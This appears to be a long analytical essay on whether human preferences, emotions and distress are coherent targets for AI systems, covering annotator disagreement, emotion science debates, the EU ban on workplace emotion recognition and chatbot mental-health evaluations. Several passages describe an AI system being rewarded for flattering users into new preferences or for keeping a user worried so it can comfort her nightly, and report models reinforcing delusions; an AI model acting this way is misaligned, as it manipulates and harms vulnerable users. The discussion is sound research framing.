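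When two PluriHarms requests meant the same thing, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time, though these figures come from only three pairs of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale might explain part of this, since someone who rates every request 100 can never be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

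### Preferences as evidence about values

Tan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences from their values and their reasons for acting. Someone who compares the blunt answer with the gentle one has to weigh honesty against kindness, and her click records only how she weighed them that time. Her preference is therefore evidence of what she values, and an AI system should not treat satisfying it as the goal. A system that learned that she cares about honesty and kindness could write a third answer that is both honest and kind.

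Tan and colleagues would keep reward learning for narrow tasks, in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. They think a general assistant should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Li gives healthcare as an example. Nurses may pay more attention to holistic care and doctors to accurate diagnosis, but both professions accept principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. Averaging their preferences could miss both the difference between their roles and the principles they share.

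Judgments about standards can be as unstable as preferences. The annotator who gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0 was judging harm, not saying what she liked. Ghafouri and colleagues add that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could apply her own meaning consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding. Standards do have an advantage, because people can write them down, notice that two of their judgments conflict, and argue about which to change. A standard such as "the assistant should not invent references" would still make sense if Chater were right about preferences, though its authority would depend on people agreeing to it.

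### Systems that shape the preferences they are scored by

A chatbot that people use every day may change what they prefer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should make this influence their main concern. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values, with every layer changing over time. Acting on a preference can also change it, most often when it was weak or uncertain.

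Suppose that users rate short answers 5 and long, flattering ones 4. After a year with a company's flattering assistant, they have grown used to it and rate the short answers 3 and the flattering ones 7. Whether the company was right to flatter them depends on which ratings we use, the original or the new. Training a system to raise its future ratings would reward it for causing this change in its users, even if nobody intended it to.

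Kanwal and Tran would treat alignment as a control problem, in which a designer models how the system's actions change both the world and people's preferences, and keeps the changes to preferences within limits. For example, people should be able to endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should not depend on manipulation. This describes the problem well, but the limits are hard to apply. After a year of flattery, a user may sincerely endorse what the assistant has done to her. As with coherent extrapolated volition, somebody has to decide which version of her should do the reflecting.

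Some influence happens earlier, when developers collect the data. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training annotators, and designing the screens they use, so that their choices better fit the assumed preference model. This could make the reward model better at predicting trained annotators' choices, but it would not show that people had preferences of that form before training.

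### Comparisons as a working proxy

A defender of comparisons can accept much of this. Annotators often compare a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that preferences are probably stable in such cases. They also accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Even the 0 in the example with two orders is useful because it doesn't train the language model to favour either answer, which may be the best approach if people's leanings depend on order.

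The formula also seems good enough for many purposes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by such comparisons. They found that giving each model a single score understates how often the better of two closely related models wins. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while both models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. But correcting for this barely changed the ranking, which is the part most people use.

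Reward models can also tolerate some random error. Wu trained two of them on 160,800 comparisons after reversing a share of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, accuracy on other comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy did not capture all the damage, though. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller network, or about 33% for the larger one. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing them on the clearest 30%, and annotators are probably most likely to make up a preference on the spot when a pair is close.

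Collecting more votes will not remove an influence that affects most annotators in the same way. In the French votes, answers with more bold text won more often, even after Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for length, vocabulary and model. Bold text may help people read, in which case the votes reflect a real advantage, or it may just look authoritative. An engineer can sometimes find out by testing whether readers understand the answer better. No comparable test exists for a question such as how frank a chatbot should be with someone who has just lost a parent, and a small change in the question's wording may decide which answer annotators prefer.

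## Whether emotion is one kind of state

A designer who doubts that annotators have settled preferences could stop asking them how a chatbot should talk to a bereaved user, and instead tell the chatbot to ease the user's distress. This instruction depends on an emotion rather than a preference, and it would be easier to follow if distress were a single kind of state that always worked the same way. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether any emotion is like that.

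### Griffiths's case against "emotion"

Paul Griffiths thinks science should drop any term that covers more than one kind, and he made his case against "emotion" in his 1997 book *What Emotions Really Are*. He explains in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* that the word covers states that probably depend on different mechanisms. Suppose a man queuing outside a nightclub feels a sharp poke in the back. He spins round with a threatening face, his body prepares to fight, and he attends only to his attacker. If she turns out to be a stranger who tripped and is apologising, his anger may be over in seconds. Griffiths calls this an affect program, a brief, automatic response that begins before the person has worked out what happened and that humans share with many other animals.

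The same man might one day reflect on years of fault-finding in his marriage and feel deep guilt. This guilt requires complicated thoughts, and it may last for months and affect what he concedes in a divorce. Griffiths first called such states higher cognitive emotions, then regretted the phrase because it suggested he had a theory of them. He also discusses people who lose their jobs and go on a killing spree. They may feel out of control while following a script they learned from news reports and fiction, which makes their state partly a social construction.

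Griffiths's test for a scientific kind is whether what we learn from a few members holds for the rest. Copper passes because a chemist who measures the melting point of a few samples knows it for all of them. Jade fails because the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and what a geologist learns from one may be false of the other. Griffiths expects us to learn little about the guilt case from studying the nightclub case. He concludes that there is no such thing as emotion, in the sense that emotion, like jade, is not a single scientific kind.

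"Jade" covers two different minerals and is still a useful word. Griffiths called his view eliminativism, but if he is right, "emotion" is likewise a fragmented kind and not an empty term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if psychologists had to drop every category with such varied members, they would have to drop memory and inference too. People use different brain systems to remember how to ride a bicycle and what happened last Tuesday, and psychologists still call both memory. The objection seems right that psychologists can keep the word "emotion", but the memory example otherwise supports Griffiths. Psychologists who study memory learned not to assume that what is true of remembering skills is also true of remembering events, and he wants roughly the same caution from psychologists who study emotion.

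One could try to reunite the category by treating guilt or jealousy as a mixture of simpler emotions. The philosopher Jesse Prinz compared complex emotions to cocktails, with a basic emotion as the liquor. Griffiths accepts that they may contain basic emotions but doubts that this is all they are, since the situations that provoke jealousy and moral indignation differ in more than how much anger and loss they involve. Louis Charland proposed instead that all emotions share one core process, which produces feelings. Griffiths replies that this class would also include many things that people don't call emotions, such as hunger, thirst, pain and probably desires.

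### Emotion in general and fear in particular

A category can fail Griffiths's test while its subdivisions pass. Vitamins, for example, are unrelated chemicals that people need and mostly cannot make for themselves, so it makes little sense to investigate the nature of vitamins in general, but vitamin C is a single chemical kind. Similarly, fear could be a single kind of state even if emotion is not. An instruction to reduce fear might then be clear even if an instruction to improve someone's emotions was not.

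Griffiths thinks anger and love probably aren't single kinds of state either, though he argues for this less fully. His main reason is that traits with the same function can have separate evolutionary origins. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, so their wings do the same job with different bone structures. A rat's fear and a human's fear probably share mechanisms because both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Someone's fright at a sudden noise and their dread of losing a job are both responses to danger, but they may be alike only in the way that bat and bird wings are. If so, we would learn about danger from a theory of all fear, but very little about the brain.

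The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has a different argument about particular emotions. She thinks anger has no distinctive pattern in the body, face or brain, even if we consider only brief episodes of the kind psychologists produce in laboratories.

### Looking for anger in the body

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies, or 204 by the count in the body of the paper, that measured people's bodies before and during an emotion. Barrett was one of the senior authors. The studies used films, memories, insults and other methods to make 8,443 people angry, afraid, happy, sad or disgusted, or to leave them neutral. The analysis used 739 results on measures such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating.

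The table gives the average change from rest on three of these measures, in standard deviations.

| Emotion | Heart rate | Breathing rate | Bursts of sweating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | too few studies | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

Emotions clearly affect the body, but no bodily change was unique to one emotion. Anger and fear raised the heart rate by almost the same amount, and people sweated about as much when happy as when angry. The largest measured change, in breathing during anger, comes from only 109 people, and its margin of error overlaps with that for fear. Results for the same emotion also varied between studies. Angry people's hearts slowed slightly in one study and sped up a great deal in another, and differences in method,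 such as using a film or a memory to evoke the emotion, explained little of this variation.

An emotion might still have a signature in the combination of changes, so Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, to identify the emotion from all the measures together. It was right 31.5% of the time, compared with 17% for choosing at random among the six categories. That comparison may overstate how well the classifier did. Anger accounted for 76 of the 247 sets of data in the main analysis, so a program that always answered "anger" might have been right about 31% of the time.

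But this was also a hard test to pass, since the classifier sorted study averages rather than individual people, and the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values because few studies had taken every measurement. Two earlier experiments did find combinations of measurements that told emotions apart, but the combinations did not match, even though both experiments used the same films and music.

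The analysis is good evidence that nobody can identify emotions from heart rates alone. It is weaker evidence for Barrett's explanation that the body's response varies to suit what the person needs to do in each situation. Siegel and colleagues could not test this explanation directly, because hardly any of the studies varied the situation systematically.

### Looking for it in the face

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined the common assumption that the face shows what someone feels. It reviewed more than 1,000 published findings about facial movements and six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The research covered adults in Western cities, children and infants, people born blind, and people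 in remote cultures.

On average, people scowled about 25% of the time when they were angry. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. By either figure, angry people usually do something else with their faces, such as crying or smiling, and people also scowl when they are confused.

This is a serious problem for recognising anger from faces, but it doesn't show that anger is not a single kind of state. Many people with influenza have no fever, and many fevers have other causes, yet influenza is a good scientific kind because a virus causes it. Anger could also be a single kind if something in the brain caused it in the way the virus causes influenza.

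No single brain region seems to distinguish one emotion from the others. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* describes more than 200 brain-imaging papers, which together revealed no region that one emotion activates both reliably and exclusively. But the search for patterns that distinguish emotions has gone better across the whole brain than in the body. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), Tor Wager, Barrett and colleagues trained a model on 148 imaging studies. It identified which of five emotions a study had examined 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

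Barrett denies that such a pattern is the brain state of anger. She compares it to the average American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014, although no actual family did. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* adds that researchers usually choose films and stories that separate the emotions as sharply as possible, and train their classifiers on the labels they already had in mind. Both points are fair, but they make her view hard to refute, because it is compatible with classifiers failing or succeeding. The evidence against it would be a pattern found in most individual episodes of anger, which an average over studies cannot show.

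### How Barrett thinks the brain constructs an emotion

Suppose Anna cannot find a parking space at the airport and misses her flight. On Barrett's account, her anger comes about roughly as follows.

1. Anna's brain prepares her body for what it expects her to do. She may have to run to the gate, so her heart speeds up.
2. She has a general feeling of how her body is doing, which is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. Barrett calls this affect. People have it all the time, and it is not yet an emotion.
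3. Her brain interprets the feeling and the situation using past experience, which Anna has learned to sort with concepts such as "anger" and "disappointment".
4. If it draws on earlier occasions when something got in her way, she experiences the unpleasantness as anger at the airport and gets ready to complain.

If Anna's brain had used a different concept, the same racing heart might have been part of anxiety or shame. And when she is angry in a meeting where she has to sit still, her body may do something different. Her brain counts both episodes as anger because they serve a similar purpose, such as dealing with an obstacle. On this view anger depends on people, as money does, and neither is imaginary. Barrett says in *Variation is the norm* that her findings don't mean "that emotions are an illusion".

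Barrett often compares an emotion to a biological species, which Darwin taught us to see as a population of varied individuals with no ideal type. The comparison helps her less than it seems to, because Griffiths uses species as a standard example of a natural kind. Members of a species share ancestors, and a biologist who dissects a few can predict a lot about the others. So variation alone cannot show that a category is merely a human grouping. Barrett and Griffiths also mean different things by "natural kind". According to Scarantino, in *How to Define Emotions Scientifically*, Barrett means a category that people discover and do not create, whereas Griffiths asks only whether the category supports reliable predictions.

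### Basic emotions and survival circuits

The affect programs in Griffiths's scheme are the psychologist Paul Ekman's basic emotions. On Ekman's view, people evolved a few responses to recurring problems such as danger or insult, and each response coordinates the face, the body and attention. His best-known evidence came from New Guinea, where people with little contact with outsiders matched photographs of faces to stories much as Americans did. He thought that each emotion is a family of related states and that people learn when to hide what they feel, so he did not claim that every angry person scowls. He did not count the startle response as an emotion because he thought it too much like a reflex.

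Defenders of this view have published their own reviews. Robert Levenson, in *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions* (1992), claimed there was enough evidence for a limited set of bodily differences. In 2010 Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies and also found distinctive patterns, though Siegel and colleagues object that she counted the most common result for each emotion without giving larger studies more weight. Levenson suspects that laboratory emotions are often too weak to produce the full pattern. That is plausible, since few people feel real terror while watching a film clip, but someone who explained every failure to find the pattern this way would never have to give up the theory.

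The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp studied old parts of the brain, below the cortex, that humans share with other mammals. He found that electrically stimulating particular sites made animals attack, flee or explore, and concluded that there are seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (or grief) and play. Such a system could correspond to the virus in the influenza comparison, because it could remain the same while the animal's behaviour and heart rate changed with the circumstances. Human imaging may have missed these systems because brain scanners capture such small, deep structures poorly. However, Panksepp wanted to explain feelings as well as behaviour, and he admitted that feelings "have so far defied neural specification". When stimulation makes an animal attack, we still have to infer that the animal feels anger.

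Joseph LeDoux thinks this inference is a mistake. His experiments on rats made the amygdala famous as the centre of fear, but since about 2012 he has argued that he was studying circuits that detect and respond to threats, making a rat freeze and its heart race. He would keep the word "fear" for the conscious feeling, which he thinks depends on the cortex and on how a person understands her situation. One reason to take him seriously is a 2013 study in which three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides panicked when they breathed air high in carbon dioxide. One of them was a woman known for not fearing snakes or violent attackers.

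LeDoux's distinction could also explain why some anxiety drugs have been disappointing. Pharmacologists often test such drugs by checking whether animals become less timid. If timid behaviour and felt fear depend on partly different systems, a drug could make a patient avoid fewer things without making her feel much better.

### Splitting anger or mapping it

Scarantino would keep the idea of basic emotions but not expect everyday words to pick them out. In *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions* (2011), he and Griffiths recast the theory as a set of questions that experiments could answer. Scientists could divide "anger" as geologists divided "jade", and ask whether a narrower group, such as sudden flashes of anger at a physical provocation, has a consistent pattern of its own. If it does, we should expect the varied results that Siegel and colleagues found, because the studies mixed several kinds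 together.

This seems the most promising way to make progress, but it can easily become circular. A researcher who selects episodes for their similar heart rates can't count that similarity as a discovery. She would have to select them by some other feature, such as what provoked the anger, and then find a consistent pattern across face, body and brain.

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner think the problem is that researchers started with too few categories. In 2017 they showed 2,185 short videos to 853 people and asked what each video made them feel. They needed at least 27 categories to account for the answers, including anxiety, horror, awe, nostalgia and empathic pain. The categories blended into one another, so a series of videos could lead from anxiety through fear to horror with no clear boundary. In 2021, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to look for 16 facial expressions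 in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that each expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world, such as weddings or fireworks.

The 2021 result is evidence against the idea that facial expressions vary without much order. It doesn't show what the people in the videos felt, because the researchers had only the recordings. Barrett could accept the map of 27 categories as a map of concepts, since the participants were describing their feelings in words they had learned. The map shows how finely people distinguish their emotions, but not whether the brain makes the same distinctions.

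Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, tried to reconcile the two camps by suggesting that basic emotion theory mainly explains how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory mainly explains what causes them in the moment. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected this because they thought it divided emotion into an objective state of the body and a subjective feeling about that state. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (November 2025) replied that the theories address different questions and could complement each other. The dispute was about how to interpret existing evidence, and neither side had changed its theory by the end of the year.

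### What "distress" could name

Suppose a crash in the kitchen wakes Anna, and her heart pounds until she sees that it was only the cat. She then lies awake until morning, feeling guilty that she has not visited her mother. We would ordinarily say she was in distress both times.

For Griffiths, the fright and the guilt are different kinds of state, and what relieves one may do nothing for the other. Seeing the cat ended the fright, but relieving the guilt may take a visit or a long conversation. A system could still follow an instruction to reduce Anna's distress, but it would have to work out which kind she had. Lasting distress often has a medical name such as depression, and Murphy and Stich (1999), in *Griffiths, Elimination and Psychopathology*, suggest that his reasoning may apply to psychiatric categories too.

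Ekman would probably call the fright fear and treat "distress" as a loose word for several unpleasant emotions, although Silvan Tomkins, whose work he built on, listed distress as a basic emotion. In Panksepp's scheme, the word covers at least two systems. He thought that one makes young animals cry out when they are separated from their mothers, and that another produces the fear of a predator. Small doses of opioids quiet the separation cries. If LeDoux is right, a drug that slowed Anna's heart might leave her just as frightened, and a designer who measured distress by heart rate would count that as a success.

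On Barrett's view, the concept Anna applies helps to make her state the emotion it is, so teaching her to interpret a pounding heart as excitement could change what she feels. Teaching her this before an exam may be kind, but it would be much less kind to teach someone in a violent home to stop thinking of her state as fear. Barrett's view also implies that a newborn, who has no emotion concepts, is not yet angry or afraid when it cries.

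People still say the baby is in distress, which suggests that they use "distress" for something broader than an emotion. They also apply it to severe thirst and pain, but not to enjoyable fear on a roller coaster. A designer could therefore define distress as any strongly unpleasant feeling, much like the negative half of the broad class that Charland proposed, without deciding what anger or guilt is. This definition would require the unpleasantness of thirst, fright and guilt to be the same sort of thing. Siegel and colleagues did not examine whether it is, and left pleasantness and unpleasantness for a separate report.

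## AI systems told to recognise or reduce distress

Some developers sell systems that they say can recognise emotions from a face or a voice, though psychologists still disagree about what an emotion is. Others train chatbots to respond well to people in distress.

### What an emotion recognition system learns

An emotion recognition system learns from photographs, videos or voice recordings with labels such as "angry" or "sad". Developers often pay annotators to look at each face and pick a label from a short list, then keep the label that most annotators picked. Sometimes they hire actors instead, and label each recording with the emotion they asked the actor to perform. They could also ask the people in the recordings how they felt, but that is slower, and impossible with photographs copied from the internet.

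Developers report the system's accuracy, which is how often it gives the right label to new examples. High accuracy on annotators' labels shows that the system reads faces the way annotators do, and high accuracy on actors' labels shows that it can recognise a performance. Neither measures what people felt, which can often differ from the labels if, as Barrett and colleagues estimated, people scowl only about 25% of the time when angry.

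Suppose a company films 1,000 workers, 100 of whom are angry. Of the angry workers, 25 scowl. So do 45 of the other 900, because they are confused or concentrating. The annotators label all 70 scowling workers "angry" and nobody else. A system that copies the annotators perfectly will score 100% against their labels. But only 25 of the 70 workers it labels angry are angry, and it misses 75 who are. Judged by what the workers felt, it classifies 88% of them correctly, while a program that always answered "not angry" would classify 90% correctly.

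A real system would use more than scowls and might do better. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the workers whether they were angry, because no known bodily measurement identifies anger. A system that accurately predicts annotators' labels is still useful to someone who cares how a face looks to other people, such as a trainee newsreader.

### The European ban

Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans marketing or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. People cannot easily refuse such systems in these settings.

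The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of a face (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). But its ban on using them at work seems to cover only emotions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. An employer may not use a camera to tell whether a worker is angry, but could perhaps use one to guess whether he intends to resign.

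In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban. According to the law firm Freshfields, they give anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust as examples of emotions, and treat physical states separately. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the facial expressions of the same six emotions. The Act's recitals, which give its reasons, count pain and fatigue as physical states. The ban therefore doesn't cover a camera that watches a lorry driver for tiredness or one that looks for signs of pain, although most people would call severe pain distressing.

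The European Commission's *Recital 44* gives the reasons for the ban. It cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary over time. It lists three shortcomings, which the scowling workers illustrate: limited reliability (most angry workers don't scowl), lack of specificity (many who scowl aren't angry) and limited generalisability (the pattern may not hold for other people). It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education.

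Some commentators worry that a ban based on weak science would lose its justification if the technology improved. *Teaching without emotions* argues that the main reason for the ban is the imbalance of power, not weak science. The ban's exceptions fit this view better, because a system that cannot recognise anger in an office will not recognise it in an office clinic either.

The ban can apply even if anger is not a single kind of state. A government could forbid people to charge money for driving out demons even though demons don't exist, and it can forbid employers to guess at their workers' anger, whatever anger turns out to be. An instruction to reduce distress requires more, because whoever follows it has to be able to tell when they have succeeded.

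### OpenAI's three categories

A chatbot that works only from what people type seems to fall outside the Act's definition, since the content of a message is not biometric data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training such a chatbot to recognise and respond to distress. OpenAI defined three categories: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI, an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. For each category, it wrote a guide to the warning signs and to good and bad replies. For example, if a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the chatbot should take his fear seriously without agreeing with him.

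None of these categories is an emotion, and some of the people in them may not be unhappy. Mania can feel wonderful, and a user who prefers the chatbot to her friends may enjoy every conversation. A system that aimed only to reduce unpleasant feelings would have no reason to address either case.

More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed the chatbot's replies or graded their safety. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared replies from the updated GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, and judged which were undesirable. OpenAI also scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 with automated graders.

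| Category | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | August GPT-5 (automated) | October GPT-5 (automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 replies) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT's replies in real conversations fell short of the company's standards 65–80% less often than before. It also estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) put this at roughly 1.2 million people in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*.

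The largest gains call for some caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests can show improvement on known weaknesses but are less likely to reveal new ones. The clinicians' comparison seems more trustworthy, though the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, and some of that agreement is luck. Two clinicians tossing coins would agree half the time, so the midpoint of that range, 74%, is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each instead called 30% of replies undesirable at random, they would agree 58% of the time, and 74% would be less than halfway.

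These figures all describe the chatbot's replies, not how users felt afterwards. OpenAI trained the system to give replies that follow its guides and that its clinicians approve of. Such replies may reduce distress, but reducing distress was not the training objective.

### Later tests

The broadest independent evidence comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. In August 2026 it published tests of 77 model versions from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users in crisis, and automated judges scored 14 behaviours that clinical experts helped define. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied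 anonymised data about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic, but these users may still differ from real ones.

Many of the remaining failures came when a user asked for help with a practical task. Recent models still helped with a story about suicide when the details suggested it was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are not good at detecting distress in such requests and will still do the task. A system that looks for sad words would miss these requests when they contain none.

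OpenAI has worked on the similar problem of requests that look harmless unless one remembers what the user said earlier. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in difficult tests with long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs came in separate conversations, the improvement was 39%. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that the share of replies that break the company's mental health rules will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI made the forecast by replaying past conversations and having the new model write the last reply.

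These tests mostly concern emergencies, but OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents one that also covers everyday conversations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, 53.5% of its 1,215 invented conversations involve no acute problem. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and a third reviewed them. Models had difficulty asking for relevant context and judging how urgent a situation was. Diario TI cautions that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own model as the grader and published the results.

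Overall scores can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examines HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations, of which 332 concerned mental health. About 15 of those 332 (4.5%) involved a suicidal crisis and about three (0.9%) involved psychosis. A model could fail all 18 and its overall score would barely change.

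### Whether clinicians agree

Clinical judgment can replace a theory of distress only if clinicians agree well enough to provide a standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight aspects of safety and quality. The psychiatrists' consistency scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they explained their ratings with coherent but different priorities, such as putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, or respecting the person's culture.

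Averaging does not resolve this kind of disagreement. Suppose a reply firmly tells a suicidal user to call a crisis line and adds little else. A psychiatrist whose priority is safety may give it 5 out of 5, while one whose priority is to keep the person talking may give it 1. The average is 3, the same as for a bland reply that both rate 3. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026) also warns that averages of experts' ratings are unreliable in high-risk cases.

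Bentley and colleagues found much higher agreement. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. An AI judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. The most likely explanation is that the clinicians answered more specific questions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to and whether it gave appropriate crisis resources. They also trained together and all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. The result shows that clinicians can agree on whether a chatbot did the things on a list. It is harder to check whether the list is right, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

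### Four replies to one upset user

Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that she has a letter from her bank and can't bring herself to open it, because she is terrified that she has fallen behind on her mortgage. The chatbot could send any of four replies, and its developer could measure the results in four ways. Anna could rate her distress from 0 to 10 before and after the reply, a clinician could rate the reply from 1 to 5, her watch could record her heart rate, or the developer could count the messages she sends over the next week.

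| Reply | Fall in reported distress | Clinician's rating | Change in heart rate (beats per minute) | Messages in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her it is probably nothing and can wait | 4 | 1 | −5 | 12 |
| Helps her plan to open it tomorrow with her sister, and suggests a debt adviser | 1 | 5 | +3 | 4 |
| Leads her through ten minutes of slow breathing | 2 | 3 | −12 | 2 |
| Chats sympathetically for an hour and invites her back any evening | 3 | 2 | −4 | 40 |

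Reassurance scores best on Anna's own report, the plan on the clinician's judgement, the breathing exercise on her heart rate, and the long chat on the message count. A developer could train a chatbot on any one of these measures and say that it responds well to distress, but each measure would produce a different chatbot.

Only part of this conflict depends on what distress is. Anna's report and her heart rate are both meant to track her state. If distress is a single state, as temperature is a single quantity, at least one of them is a poor measure of it, and researchers could try to find out which. If the feeling and the bodily response instead depend on partly separate systems, as LeDoux argues for fear, both may be accurate about different things. Jafari and colleagues note that mental health clinicians rely on patients' reports and behaviour and on expert consensus, and use biological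 tests mainly to rule out other explanations, so the watch cannot settle the conflict.

The clinician rates the reply, partly by what it will do for Anna later, and the message count shows how much she uses the service. Unlike the other measures, neither measures her distress, so both would conflict with the others even if all distress came from one cluster of cells.

### When relief leaves the cause alone

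Reassurance is the easiest way to lower the distress that Anna reports. It takes one sentence and she does not have to do anything, but the letter is still on the table.

Suppose her distress is 8 each evening, reassurance brings it down to 4, and by the next evening it is back at 8. A system that earns a point for every point of distress it removes will earn 14 × 4 = 56 points over two weeks. If it helps her make a plan instead, her distress falls only from 8 to 7 that evening. The next day she opens the letter and agrees a repayment schedule, and her evening distress is 2 from then on. The system earns 1 point. It scores higher by keeping her worried and comforting her every night, even if nobody intended this.

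The designer could instead measure the level of Anna's distress each evening, after any conversation. Average distress is then 4 with reassurance and (7 + 13 × 2)/14, or about 2.4, with the plan, so the system would choose the plan. But the designer would also have to ask Anna on evenings when she did not use the chatbot, because a company that surveys only returning users will hear mostly from those who still have a problem.

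It is sometimes right to relieve distress without removing its cause. Nobody can remove the cause of a bereaved user's grief, and Anna may need to breathe slowly for ten minutes before she can think about a plan. An AI system cannot distinguish these cases from the unopened letter by measured distress alone, since distress could fall from 8 to 4 in all of them.

### Risk categories or a definition of distress

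If "distress" covers several different states rather than a single kind, the instruction "reduce distress" seems ill-defined, because it does not specify which of them to reduce. The designer can partly fix this with a more specific instruction. "Reduce the distress that users report a month later" is clear enough to follow, whatever distress turns out to be. She still has to choose that measure over others, and discoveries about the brain would not settle that choice.

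The other conclusion is that clinicians' categories of risk are enough, even if distress is not a single emotion. They work well for emergencies. A chatbot that notices someone is planning suicide can ask about it and direct them to a crisis line, whether they feel guilt, grief, fear or a mixture. The improvement Transluce measured in newer models did not depend on a theory of emotion. The psychiatrists' disagreement is a serious objection to scoring replies by general impression, but a weaker one to scoring them against a list of specific failures.

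Risk categories are more useful for ruling out replies than for choosing among the rest. Jafari and colleagues include encouraging avoidance among their risks for people with anxiety, which would count against telling Anna that the letter can wait. Neither the breathing exercise nor the long chat is clearly dangerous, and a chatbot that offered her one of them every night might not break any rule for some time. If she kept coming back, OpenAI's category of emotional reliance might eventually apply, but Anna needs help with her mortgage.

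## Happiness and wellbeing: one target or several

If Anna opens the letter from her bank and agrees a repayment schedule, her life has gone better, even if the evening was miserable. Because of cases like this, a designer might decide that reducing distress is too narrow a target, and tell an AI system to make people happy or promote their wellbeing. Psychologists and philosophers use "happiness" and "wellbeing" for at least four different things.

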